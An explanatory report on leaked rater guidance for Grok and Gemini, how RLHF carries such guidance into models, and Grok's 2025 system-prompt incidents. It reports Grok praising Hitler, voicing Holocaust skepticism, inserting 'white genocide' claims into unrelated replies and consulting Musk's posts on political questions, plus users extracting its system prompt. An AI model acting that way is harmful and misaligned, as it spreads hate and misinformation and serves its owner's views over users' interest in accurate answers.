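# Reported instructions to the people who rated Grok and Gemini, 2024–2025

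## How instructions to raters shape a chatbot

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the company Elon Musk launched in 2023. Gemini is Google's chatbot. Thousands of people write, correct and score answers for the two companies, following written rules about what a good answer looks like. xAI calls these workers AI tutors. The people who do similar work on Gemini are called raters, and those described in news reports work for outside firms. The rules for both groups, known as rater guidance, are internal documents. TechCrunch, Business Insider and the Guardian reported on parts of them between December 2024 and September 2025.

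The reports matter because training can turn a single instruction to raters into a lasting pattern in a chatbot's answers, and users who see the pattern have no way of knowing about the instruction.

### From a rater's screen to a changed model

A chatbot starts out as a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers call this learning stage pre-training. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore train it further, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most human judgments are used at this stage.

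*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full public account of how OpenAI used the method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have changed many details since then, but the outline still holds. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also scored single answers from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice. Finally, they ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 preference comparisons, which are judgments that one of two answers is better.

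OpenAI told its raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. Suppose a rater compares several answers to a question that the OpenAI team put to its finished model, "What happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed?" One answer states that the pumpkin will almost certainly burst. Another explains that the outcome depends on the size of the pumpkin, the speed of the ball and the distance between them. The first answer is better, but a rater who takes the instruction seriously may well rank the second highest.

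Developers then use the ranking to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. During training, a formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Once the reward model predicts the raters' choices reasonably well, it replaces them. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. OpenAI ran this last stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The rater who ranked the pumpkin answers never reads the chatbot's new answers, but a preference for hedging can still affect them through the reward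 model.

When the researchers asked the finished model about the pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging came partly from the instruction to reward humility. They did not run an experiment to isolate that cause, and they wrote that how different instructions affect model behavior needed more study. This is one of the few cases where the people who wrote the guidance have publicly linked an unwanted behavior to it.

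Training of this kind takes little computing for its effect. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for the pre-training of GPT-3, and raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group about 70% of the time. A rule in the guidance therefore makes some kinds of answer more common without guaranteeing any particular one.

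Raters' preferences can also affect chatbots built by other developers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes post-training a chatbot without collecting new human ratings, using a reward model that another group had released openly. Whatever preferences went into that reward model now influence a chatbot whose developers may never have seen the guidance behind them.

### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

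Developers also pay people to compare finished versions of a chatbot. Engineers don't use these ratings to train a reward model, but they may use them to decide which version to keep.

Google has used human ratings both to train models and to evaluate them. *Gemma* (2024) describes how its researchers built a family of smaller, openly released models. They collected pairs of answers from human raters and trained a reward model on them, then tested the release candidates in separate human studies. On about 1,000 prompts, the larger Gemma model had a 61.2% win rate against a model from the French company Mistral.

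Raters' instructions can differ depending on whether their work will be used to train a model or to evaluate it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models. Anyone who had seen only one set of instructions would have misjudged the priorities in the other. A leaked page of instructions for Grok or Gemini could mislead readers in the same way.

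Google publicly describes the ratings as a form of measurement. After TechCrunch reported on the company's raters in December 2024, spokesperson Shira McNamara said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but provide helpful data in aggregate, according to Android Authority. Google describes the work of its search raters in nearly the same words, saying that their responses help evaluate changes and do not directly affect ranking.

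For Gemini, that description is hard to reconcile with Google's own research papers. *Gemini* (2023) reports that human raters state preferences between candidate answers, a reward model learns from this feedback, and reinforcement learning then uses that model to train Gemini. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also lists reinforcement learning from "Human and Critic Feedback" among its methods. McNamara's statement can still be literally true, because she was speaking of raters across many Google products and a rating that works through a reward model acts indirectly. But it would be a mistake to read her statement as a denial that human ratings train Gemini.

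It is harder to establish whether a particular contractor's ratings are used to train a chatbot. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that Ricardo Levario, a former rater at the contractor GlobalLogic, often graded and rewrote AI answers or drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. Rewritten answers are better suited to training a model than to measuring its performance, so his account suggests that at least some of the work was used for training.

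xAI has been plainer about the principle and just as quiet about the details. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company lists supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which the company issued under its newer name, repeats the phrase. "Synthetic" signals come from other models. Neither card gives the proportions, and both describe models newer than the ones that tutors were training when the instructions leaked.

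### Guidance, system prompts and public specifications

Rater guidance is one of three kinds of text that describe how a chatbot should behave. News coverage often doesn't distinguish between them, although they have different readers and are used at different stages.

| Text | Who reads it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rater guidance | Tutors, raters and their supervisors; sometimes an AI model that scores answers in their place | Ratings and model answers, and through training the chatbot itself |
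| System prompt | The finished chatbot, before each conversation | Answers, for as long as the text stays in place; the parameters remain as they were |
| Public specification | Users, researchers and regulators; staff who turn it into guidance, training data or tests | Nothing directly; its effect depends on what the developer does with it |

A company can edit a system prompt in minutes. xAI publishes Grok's, and the AI accountability researcher Aaron Snoswell observed in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that the company was updating it daily in July 2025. A change to rater guidance takes longer to affect the chatbot, since people must produce new ratings and engineers must then train on them. It is also harder to undo, because withdrawing the guidance doesn't change the model's parameters, and the old preference stays until further training removes it.

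A chatbot's training and its system prompt can shape the same behavior. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a system prompt that adds protections "on top of our safety training". An outsider who sees only the answers will struggle to tell the effects of one from those of the other. When Grok produced pro-Nazi posts in July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison guessed that two lines in the system prompt were to blame, then added a reader's objection that it was credulous to blame a prompt update.

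In *SpecEval* (2025), three paid raters judged whether each answer complied with a given statement from OpenAI's Model Spec, a well-known public specification that served as their guidance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, notes that outsiders cannot check whether a model matches the specification its annotators received, because the industry's work is closed. Although the Model Spec is public, how OpenAI translates it into data collection is not. Guidance can also be ambiguous, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) adds that without documentation it is difficult to trace how a given guideline affected the ratings.

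How much readers can learn about a developer's intentions from its guidance to raters depends on what the developer wants from them. A company might ask for raters' expertise, or treat them as representatives of the public. It might also use them as what Coyne calls an "extension" of the designers, where raters answer as they think the designers would and the designers are free to overrule them. One sign of this is that the company tests raters against answers it has already marked. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT, choosing contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. When a company uses raters as an extension of its designers, its guidance is a fairly direct account of what it wants.

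### Two workforces

xAI recruits most of its tutors itself. From the start of 2026 it sought accountants, finance experts, scientists and even comedians, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), while its rivals typically relied on large numbers of contractors from outside firms. Perfil, which carried the same Bloomberg report in Spanish, put the team at hundreds of tutors in the United States and other markets. The hiring pause itself was temporary and had to do at least partly with an overloaded human resources department. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and xAI did not respond to them.

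The Grok instructions leaked before xAI cut its data annotation team. In September 2025 the company laid off at least 500 of its 1,500 annotators and turned toward specialists, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which cites Business Insider. Tutors, whom NDTV Profit's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers To Teach Grok Finance* calls "staffers", feed data into Grok and adjust its responses. One job listing offered finance experts up to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Poaching Wall Street Talent for Grok*.

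Google buys much of this work. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, had about 1,400 raters on a Google contract in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, told Fraizer that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. Google publishes no figure of its own. Generalist raters at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually hold a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more. Some raters were hired through staffing agencies, which put another company between them and Google.

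These arrangements affect who writes the rules. At xAI, the tutors and their managers work for the same company, with few layers between them and its leadership. In June 2026, for example, an engineer from Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's company SpaceX, took over the tutors' team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). A document from that team is probably in xAI's own words. On a Google project, a rule might come from a Google engineer, a GlobalLogic manager interpreting Google's wishes, or a rater like Levario assigned to draft instructions. A leaked Gemini rule is therefore good evidence of what raters had to do, but weaker evidence that someone at Google chose the words.

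Employment arrangements also affect who leaks the instructions. xAI's current and former employees can leak its rules. Google's rules can come out through workers whom Google does not regard as its employees, many of whom have been in open conflict with the firm that does employ them. Levario lost his job in February 2025 after circulating a union survey on pay and filing a whistleblower complaint. Fortune (2025) covered the labor complaint that followed. That September, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people on the Google project, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Workers in that position have reasons to talk to journalists, but they have usually seen little beyond the rules for their own project.

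### The kinds of evidence

Most of what the public knows about these instructions comes from quoted documents, workers' accounts and company statements. Quoted documents are the strongest evidence because readers can examine the actual wording, as they could when Business Insider quoted xAI's onboarding material for tutors. But a reporter chose those passages, and a written rule may be out of date or widely ignored. OpenAI's researchers, for example, kept revising their InstructGPT instructions to fix confusing parts, so a page leaked halfway through the project would have shown only one stage of them.

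Workers can describe what documents leave out, such as how strictly managers enforced a rule and how much time a task allowed. The broadest such account, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. The sample is small and spans many employers, and one of the two organizations behind the report is a union campaigning for these workers. Non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from speaking, which helps explain why so many accounts are anonymous.

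Company statements are attributed and dated but carefully worded. Google was responding to criticism when it claimed that ratings have no direct effect. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, about 1,800 raters asking for better pay called themselves "essential contributors to the accuracy, safety, and efficacy" of Google's AI products. xAI has said little. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* lists how the company acquires its training data, including through human annotation, as "Not disclosed".

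## xAI's instructions to tutors on "woke" and biased answers

In February 2025 Business Insider described internal documents in which xAI told its tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" when they reviewed Grok's answers. "Woke" once described people alert to racial injustice, and critics now use it for progressive politics they consider excessive or dogmatic. "Cancel culture" is a disapproving name for campaigns to shun or punish people over views others find offensive. Tutors who agreed that Grok should avoid both could still disagree about which answers contained them.

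Musk had complained about progressive bias in chatbots since before he launched xAI. In April 2023 he told Fox News that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be politically correct and to say "untruthful things", according to Rumage's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. On this view, political correctness is a kind of inaccuracy, so tutors who remove it make Grok more truthful without making it partisan. Critics of the tutor rules think xAI was replacing one bias with another.

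The tutors included both contractors and employees, and xAI advertised pay of $35 to $65 an hour, according to Futurism's *Fire in the Hole*. Most other outlets' coverage of the rules is based on the Business Insider article, so the number of reports adds little confirmation. CBS News and Dawn, for example, republished the same essay by Snoswell.

### What tutors had to look for

Accounts differ on how much tutors had to do. Snoswell writes that tutors had to look for the two faults, while Musk Watch, a news site that covers Musk, says they had to be wary of them. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI advised tutors to mark examples that expressed "woke ideology". Rumage reports that reviewers had to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

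Suppose a user asks when Swiss women gained the right to vote in federal elections, and Grok correctly answers 1971. A tutor watching for ideology has nothing to mark, but one instructed to challenge answers about feminism starts out suspicious of the subject and may look for a fault that isn't there.

Only one reported example shows how xAI's staff applied the standard. Rumage reports that Grok had answered that Disney's diversity quota could help support "meaningful representation", and employees flagged the answer as a violation of xAI's principles. The answer was cautious, since it did not call the quota fair or advise Disney to keep it.

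There is still a case for flagging the answer. Supporters of such programs use the phrase "meaningful representation," which assumes that representation is worth pursuing. A newspaper editor might ask a reporter to attribute the phrase to those supporters. The employees were enforcing an ordinary standard of neutrality if they objected only to the missing attribution, but they were removing one side's argument if they objected to Grok mentioning any benefit of a quota. It is hard to tell which without the user's question and the rest of Grok's answer.

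xAI also advised tutors to avoid "social phobias" such as racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*. This might mean only that Grok should not produce racist or antisemitic statements, which is a common rule for chatbots. It might also mean that Grok should stay away from racism as a subject, and that would damage some of its answers. Nobody can properly explain why Black families in American cities own fewer homes than white families without discussing discrimination in housing and lending. The DeepLearning.AI article presents the advice as evidence that xAI "imposes its own bias", which makes more sense if tutors were supposed to avoid the subject.

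### Two rules about taking sides

xAI's onboarding documents also contained general rules about opinions. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", as Snoswell quotes them. Yet it should also avoid responses that claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Journalists call that fault false balance.

Each rule is reasonable by itself. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, and the rule against imposing opinions may discourage Grok from flattering a user's politics. The rule against false balance keeps it from treating a settled question as open.

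The rule against imposing opinions can conflict with the rule against false balance. Suppose a user writes, "COVID-19 vaccines killed millions of people, didn't they?" The correct answer is no, which denies the user's bias. A tutor who takes the first rule literally would mark that answer down, while a tutor trying to prevent false balance would accept only that answer.

Tutors can resolve this conflict by reading "opinion" narrowly. Grok can say that the vaccines did not kill millions of people without imposing an opinion on anyone, because that is a finding. Tutors would then expect Grok to correct users about facts and stay out of disputes about values. This reading combines the two rules sensibly, and xAI may well have intended it.

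It doesn't settle the Disney case, though. Researchers could measure whether a quota changed whom the company hired, but not whether the change was worth the harm to applicants who lost out, because that depends on how much weight a person gives each. A tutor who marks an answer down for false balance here must first decide that one side of a moral and political argument lacks merit.

xAI could leave that decision to each tutor, but the ratings would then vary with the tutors' own politics. OpenAI's raters often disagreed even about answers that had nothing to do with politics. A company that wants consistent ratings has good reason to supply worked examples. Whoever chooses the examples then decides which arguments lack merit, and the tutors carry the decision out.

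Musk has shown he is willing to make such decisions himself. In June 2025, a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that, according to the data, right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called this "objectively false" and said he was working on it, according to Musk Watch. This was four months after the tutor rules became public, and it doesn't prove that he had any part in writing them. In July, Fortune (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes at xAI.

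That June he also invited X users to post "divisive facts" for Grok's training, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists replies that falsely claimed that secondhand smoke exposure isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Snoswell points out that outsiders don't know whether xAI used any of this material. If it did, somebody at the company had to decide which replies were true.

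The Trump administration took on the same problem in July 2025, when it issued orders against "woke" AI. According to *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), the orders made federal funding depend on "politically neutral" systems and barred agencies from buying models that put ideology ahead of truthfulness. The paper argues that the criteria for political bias and truthfulness are inherently contestable, and that the policy therefore gives officials a way to discipline developers. This is right about questions like the Disney quota, but it goes too far for claims like the one about vaccine deaths, where the evidence is clear enough for any honest reviewer.

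### Scoring a plain yes and a qualified yes

An invented example shows how much depends on the person applying the rules. Suppose a user asks, "Is it unfair for Disney to use a diversity quota?" and a tutor has to score two answers:

- Plain yes: "Yes. A quota favors some applicants because of the group they belong to."
- Qualified yes: "Yes, it can be unfair to individual applicants, although it may also support meaningful representation."

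xAI's scoring scale is not public, so the scores below use the 1-to-7 scale from InstructGPT. They are illustrations and do not come from any real tutor.

| How the tutor approaches the answers | Plain yes | Qualified yes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants Grok to avoid imposing an opinion on a disputed question | 3 | 6 |
| Wants to prevent false balance, and thinks the case for quotas has no merit | 6 | 3 |
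| Wants to prevent false balance, but thinks the case for quotas has some merit | 3 | 6 |
| Copies the decision that xAI's employees made about the Disney answer | 6 | 2 |

The two tutors who want to prevent false balance follow the same rule but rank the answers in opposite orders only because they disagree about quotas. A tutor who copies the employees' decision doesn't need an opinion about quotas. That tutor marks down the qualified yes because it contains nearly the same claim that the employees flagged. If most tutors do this, their ratings will favor the plain yes, and training can pass that preference on to Grok.

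Now suppose the user asks the reverse question, "Is it unfair for Disney to drop its diversity quota?" The plain yes is "Yes. Dropping it will shut out people the company has long overlooked." The qualified yes adds that quotas can also be unfair to individual applicants. A tutor who dislikes hedging would again prefer the plain yes. But a tutor looking for "woke ideology" would probably flag the plain yes and score the qualified one higher. That tutor marks an answer down for a qualification that helps the progressive side and up for one that helps the conservative side.

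Matched questions of this kind would fairly test whether xAI's tutors were neutral. Outsiders would need the tutors' ratings to run the test, and xAI keeps those private.

The rule against false balance doesn't favor either political side by itself. If a user asks whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election fairly, the best answer is a plain yes, and a tutor who applied the rule properly would prefer it, even though it would annoy many of Trump's supporters. Adding "although many people believe it was stolen" would be accurate about public opinion but would suggest a doubt that the evidence doesn't support. Any slant would have to come from the faults that xAI told tutors to look for and the examples it gave them. The reported faults are ones that conservatives complain about, and none of the accounts cited here includes a matching instruction to look for right-wing ideology.

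### Neutrality or a political slant

At least one xAI worker thought the slant was deliberate, telling Business Insider, "The general idea seems to be that we're training the MAGA version of ChatGPT" (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*). MAGA stands for "Make America Great Again", Trump's slogan, and also refers to his political movement. The worker had presumably seen the rules in use, which gives the remark some weight. But it is one person's impression from a team of about 1,500, and "seems" suggests that the worker was guessing at the company's purpose.

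The best defense of the rules is that Grok already leaned left and xAI was correcting it. Conservatives began complaining about the chatbot soon after its release in late 2023. When the psychologist and commentator Jordan Peterson objected to its "woke" answers, Musk agreed and blamed the internet, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". The complaint had some outside support. The researcher David Rozado had given Grok a political quiz and found its answers left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT's.

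xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin offered a more specific explanation in December 2024. xAI had struggled to filter "biased ChatGPT responses" out of its training data, he said, and had confirmed that they were "the primary reason for why Grok still gives biased answers today". The mechanism is plausible. People post ChatGPT's answers all over the web, and a model that learns from those pages can pick up ChatGPT's habits along with its facts. But Babuschkin had an interest in blaming a competitor, and Musk Watch, which quotes him, gives no data behind the claim.

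If he was right, one-sided instructions to tutors would make some sense, because a bias in one direction has to be corrected in the other. A company that finds its chatbot repeating progressive phrases without attribution might reasonably tell reviewers to watch for those phrases and say less about conservative ones, which appear less often.

To correct Grok's political tilt without overcorrecting, xAI would have needed a measure of political neutrality and a way to tell when Grok had reached it. It might have asked people of different political views to judge the same answers, or compared Grok's replies to matched questions like the two about Disney. No such check appears in the accounts of the tutor rules. Without one, tutors would keep marking down progressive answers after the original tilt had disappeared.

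Not everyone agrees that Grok leaned left. In July 2025 an expert named Hansen told Fortune that Grok had always been more right-leaning than other chatbots. This doesn't necessarily contradict Musk, because if most chatbots lean left, Grok could be to their right and still be left of center. But Rozado found that the early Grok was slightly to the left of ChatGPT, so "always" is probably too strong.

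Lee makes a different objection, that Grok's supposedly woke answers were simply true. He argues that a model trained on credible research will answer that climate change is urgent and vaccines work, and that its answers could satisfy its critics only by disregarding that research. He notes that when Grok 3 came out in February 2025, the same month as the Business Insider report, X users complained that Grok was becoming more "woke" as it became more capable.

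His argument is convincing about vaccines but much less so elsewhere. His list of truths also includes the claim that diversity programs have measurable benefits for companies and societies, which researchers still dispute. A model's training text is also not a neutral record of what is true, because developers choose it and give some sources more weight than others. Snoswell notes that OpenAI showed GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets because it considered Wikipedia higher quality. That may have been a good choice, but it was a human judgment, as xAI's rules were.

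xAI is not the only company to have adjusted a chatbot toward its own preferences. In February 2024 Google had to apologize after Gemini produced images of female popes and Black Nazis. It had tried to make sure that a request for a picture of a lawyer, for instance, didn't always return a white man. Musk and others on the right took the episode as proof of progressive bias in Silicon Valley. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that all models are "aligned" to some set of ideals or preferences. If so, the fact that xAI had preferences is no great discovery, and the stronger complaint is about how it described them. Snoswell thinks Musk is both more honest than his competitors, because his influence is so easy to see, and more deceptive, because he claims objectivity.

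Musk and Babuschkin said openly that Grok's answers were too progressive, and the worker who talked about a MAGA chatbot thought xAI was pushing them the other way. In both accounts, the company was trying to move Grok to the right. They differ over how far it meant to go, and the reported rules don't settle that. The Disney example counts against the view that xAI was aiming for the center, because a company with that aim would have little reason to flag such a mild statement of one side's case. But it is only one example, and an employee may have been overzealous.

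xAI does not appear to have explained the rules. The Pratt Perspective (2025), in *Grok AI*, gives the company's response to the leak as "None". That is weak evidence, since the author compiled the report with the help of several chatbots, Grok among them. Czopek received no answer from xAI either, but she had asked about hate speech in July and not about the tutors.

xAI responded quickly to a different criticism later in February 2025, when users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without asking anyone and who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". It would have been harder to blame a lone employee for the tutor rules, because xAI used them to train its own staff.

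## Grok's public instructions and its measured political answers in 2025

Outsiders could not see the tutor rules, but for much of 2025 they could read Grok's system prompt. At first they had to ask the chatbot for it, which is how X users found the February instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Babuschkin's defense that "the system is working as it should". He argued that xAI had kept the prompt open and withdrew the instruction once users complained. His defense was reasonable for the prompt, but nobody outside xAI could have caught a bad tutor rule that way.

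Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected extra training or some other hidden control. Grok also draws on live posts and web pages, so new search results could have changed its answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about its other controls.

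### "White genocide" and the published prompts

On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball, taxes or a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the system prompt early that morning. The company restored the old text and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking changes to it. It also promised stricter review of edits and a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

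That same week, Grok said it was skeptical that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggested that the unauthorized edit may also have caused this, because it reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. But the reported wording of that edit comes from Grok itself, and chatbots sometimes invent instructions when users ask for them.

In its approved May prompt, xAI also told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. xAI strengthened that instruction in July.

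### The July 2025 posts

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday evening the company added several lines to the published prompt, including an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and one encouraging "claims which are politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". On July 8 Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

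Two facts weaken the case for blaming the new lines, despite their timing. The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* that Grok had repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood before the lines appeared. That same weekend, Grok also partly blamed Musk and Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, which a chatbot loyal to the right would be unlikely to do.

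The second problem is that xAI blamed different lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation, that an update late on July 7 had brought a set of old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, and traced the behavior to three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
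- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

The second line helps explain why the posts became so extreme. Grok was instructed to match the tone of a thread, so a user who filled one with hatred of Jews also set the tone for Grok's replies. The company said that Grok had put this instruction ahead of its "core values" and reinforced users' existing leanings.

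Willison, who had first suspected the published lines, then pointed out that the line about offending people was not in xAI's published prompt history. Less than two months after promising to publish its prompts, xAI was running Grok on instructions the public could not see. Outsiders couldn't repeat the ablations either, so the explanation depends on xAI's own account.

Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, sometimes consulted Musk's views, a behavior that no prompt explained. When users asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts about it. When asked about New York's mayoral election, it compared Zohran Mamdani's proposals with "Elon's vision", according to tests by the news agency AFP, whose report SpaceDaily carried. AFP found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases.

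The published prompt instructed Grok 4 to seek sources representing all sides. Willison thought the model most likely based its opinions on Musk's because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. xAI also thought the prompt was only part of the problem, since a developer's note in it said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

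### The prompt beside the tutor rules

*Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, reproduces a version of the Grok 4 prompt. The prompt's line on political questions and the other published instructions appear below, next to the reported tutor rules.

| Subject | Tutor rules reported in February 2025 | Published prompt, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Don't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias | On subjective political questions, Grok may ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and seek a "non-partisan viewpoint" |
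| Disputed subjects | Don't claim that both sides have merit when they do not | Find diverse sources representing all parties |
| Political content | Look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" | Don't avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated |
| News media | None reported | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased |
| Musk's opinions | None reported | Don't base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI |

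The July prompt and the tutor rules both combine a promise of neutrality with an instruction addressing a fault that conservatives often complain about. A reader of the prompt could therefore have guessed the general direction of the tutor rules.

The published prompt and the tutor rule differ in their details. The prompt permits political incorrectness subject to a standard of evidence. The tutor rule is an instruction to find a fault, and no account of it mentions such a standard. For example, xAI's employees flagged the Disney answer, which said that a diversity quota could support meaningful representation. A user who had read the whole prompt would have had no reason to expect them to mark that answer down, because nothing in the prompt forbids Grok from saying this.

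### The New York Times test

In September 2025 the New York Times published a test of how much these changes had changed Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, through Grok's API, which lets programmers query a model directly. They placed xAI's old system prompts before the questions to recreate earlier versions of the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The analysis covered thousands of answers.

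By July 11, xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData, a data visualization site. With 41 questions, that means at least 21 answers moved right and around 14 moved left.

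Heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers had become more conservative since May, but swung sharply left just after the MechaHitler posts and then back again within days. xAI had temporarily withdrawn the line about political incorrectness after the posts. On July 11 it told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

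Grok's answer to a question about gender changed sharply between prompts. With the July 8 prompt, it said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but with the July 11 prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two. The answer moved right even though the subject was social, so the split between economic and social subjects was only a tendency.

Grok's answers sometimes changed soon after Musk complained about them. In July Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised a fix. By the next morning Grok was warning about low fertility rates, one of Musk's favorite subjects, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). A change that fast almost certainly came from an edited prompt, not from new ratings.

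The test found that Grok's answers shifted to the right, but it did not measure whether they became more or less accurate. On some questions, a change in position is hard to separate from a change in accuracy. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which did not supply those statistics, it said that data associated the left with more violent incidents. The Decoder notes that several studies support the claim Musk had objected to in June, that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Incidents and deaths are different measures, and the counts depend on which incidents researchers include.

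Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes another test, in which researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. They found that the chatbots generally had not changed in response to Washington's politics, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

### Separating the tutors' work from the prompt

The Times's method was good for studying prompts, but it could not isolate the tutors' influence. If the reporters ran every old prompt on the same model, that influence was the same each time and caused none of the changes in Grok's answers between versions. If they switched from Grok 3 to Grok 4 partway through, the training data, the ratings and the model itself all changed along with the prompt.

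The closest thing to a control is a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions it gives Grok on X. This "Unprompted Grok" answered the same questions much more neutrally, similar to ChatGPT or Gemini. Its answers may still be somewhat left of center, since the Times also noted studies in which most major chatbots lean left.

Comparing Grok's answers with and without the X prompt shows the prompt's effect, but not how far tutors had already moved the model. Suppose that on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), Grok scores −2 without the prompt and +3 with it. The prompt accounts for the five-point difference, but the −2 could come from a model that began at −6 and that tutors moved a long way to the right, or from one that they hardly moved. Babuschkin's complaint that ChatGPT's answers had contaminated Grok's training data makes the first possibility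 worth taking seriously.

To find out how the tutors' "woke" rule affected Grok's answers, xAI would have to train two copies of the same pre-trained model, one on ratings made under the rule and one on ratings made without it, and then ask both the same questions with the same prompt.

The results count against the strong claim that the tutor rules had already made Grok conservative. Tutors who followed those rules should have had their greatest effect on subjects like discrimination and gender, but those were the subjects on which Grok still tended to lean left five months after the rules leaked. Perhaps the tutors applied the rules loosely, or xAI gave their ratings little weight, or pre-training had left a leftward lean too strong for them to remove.

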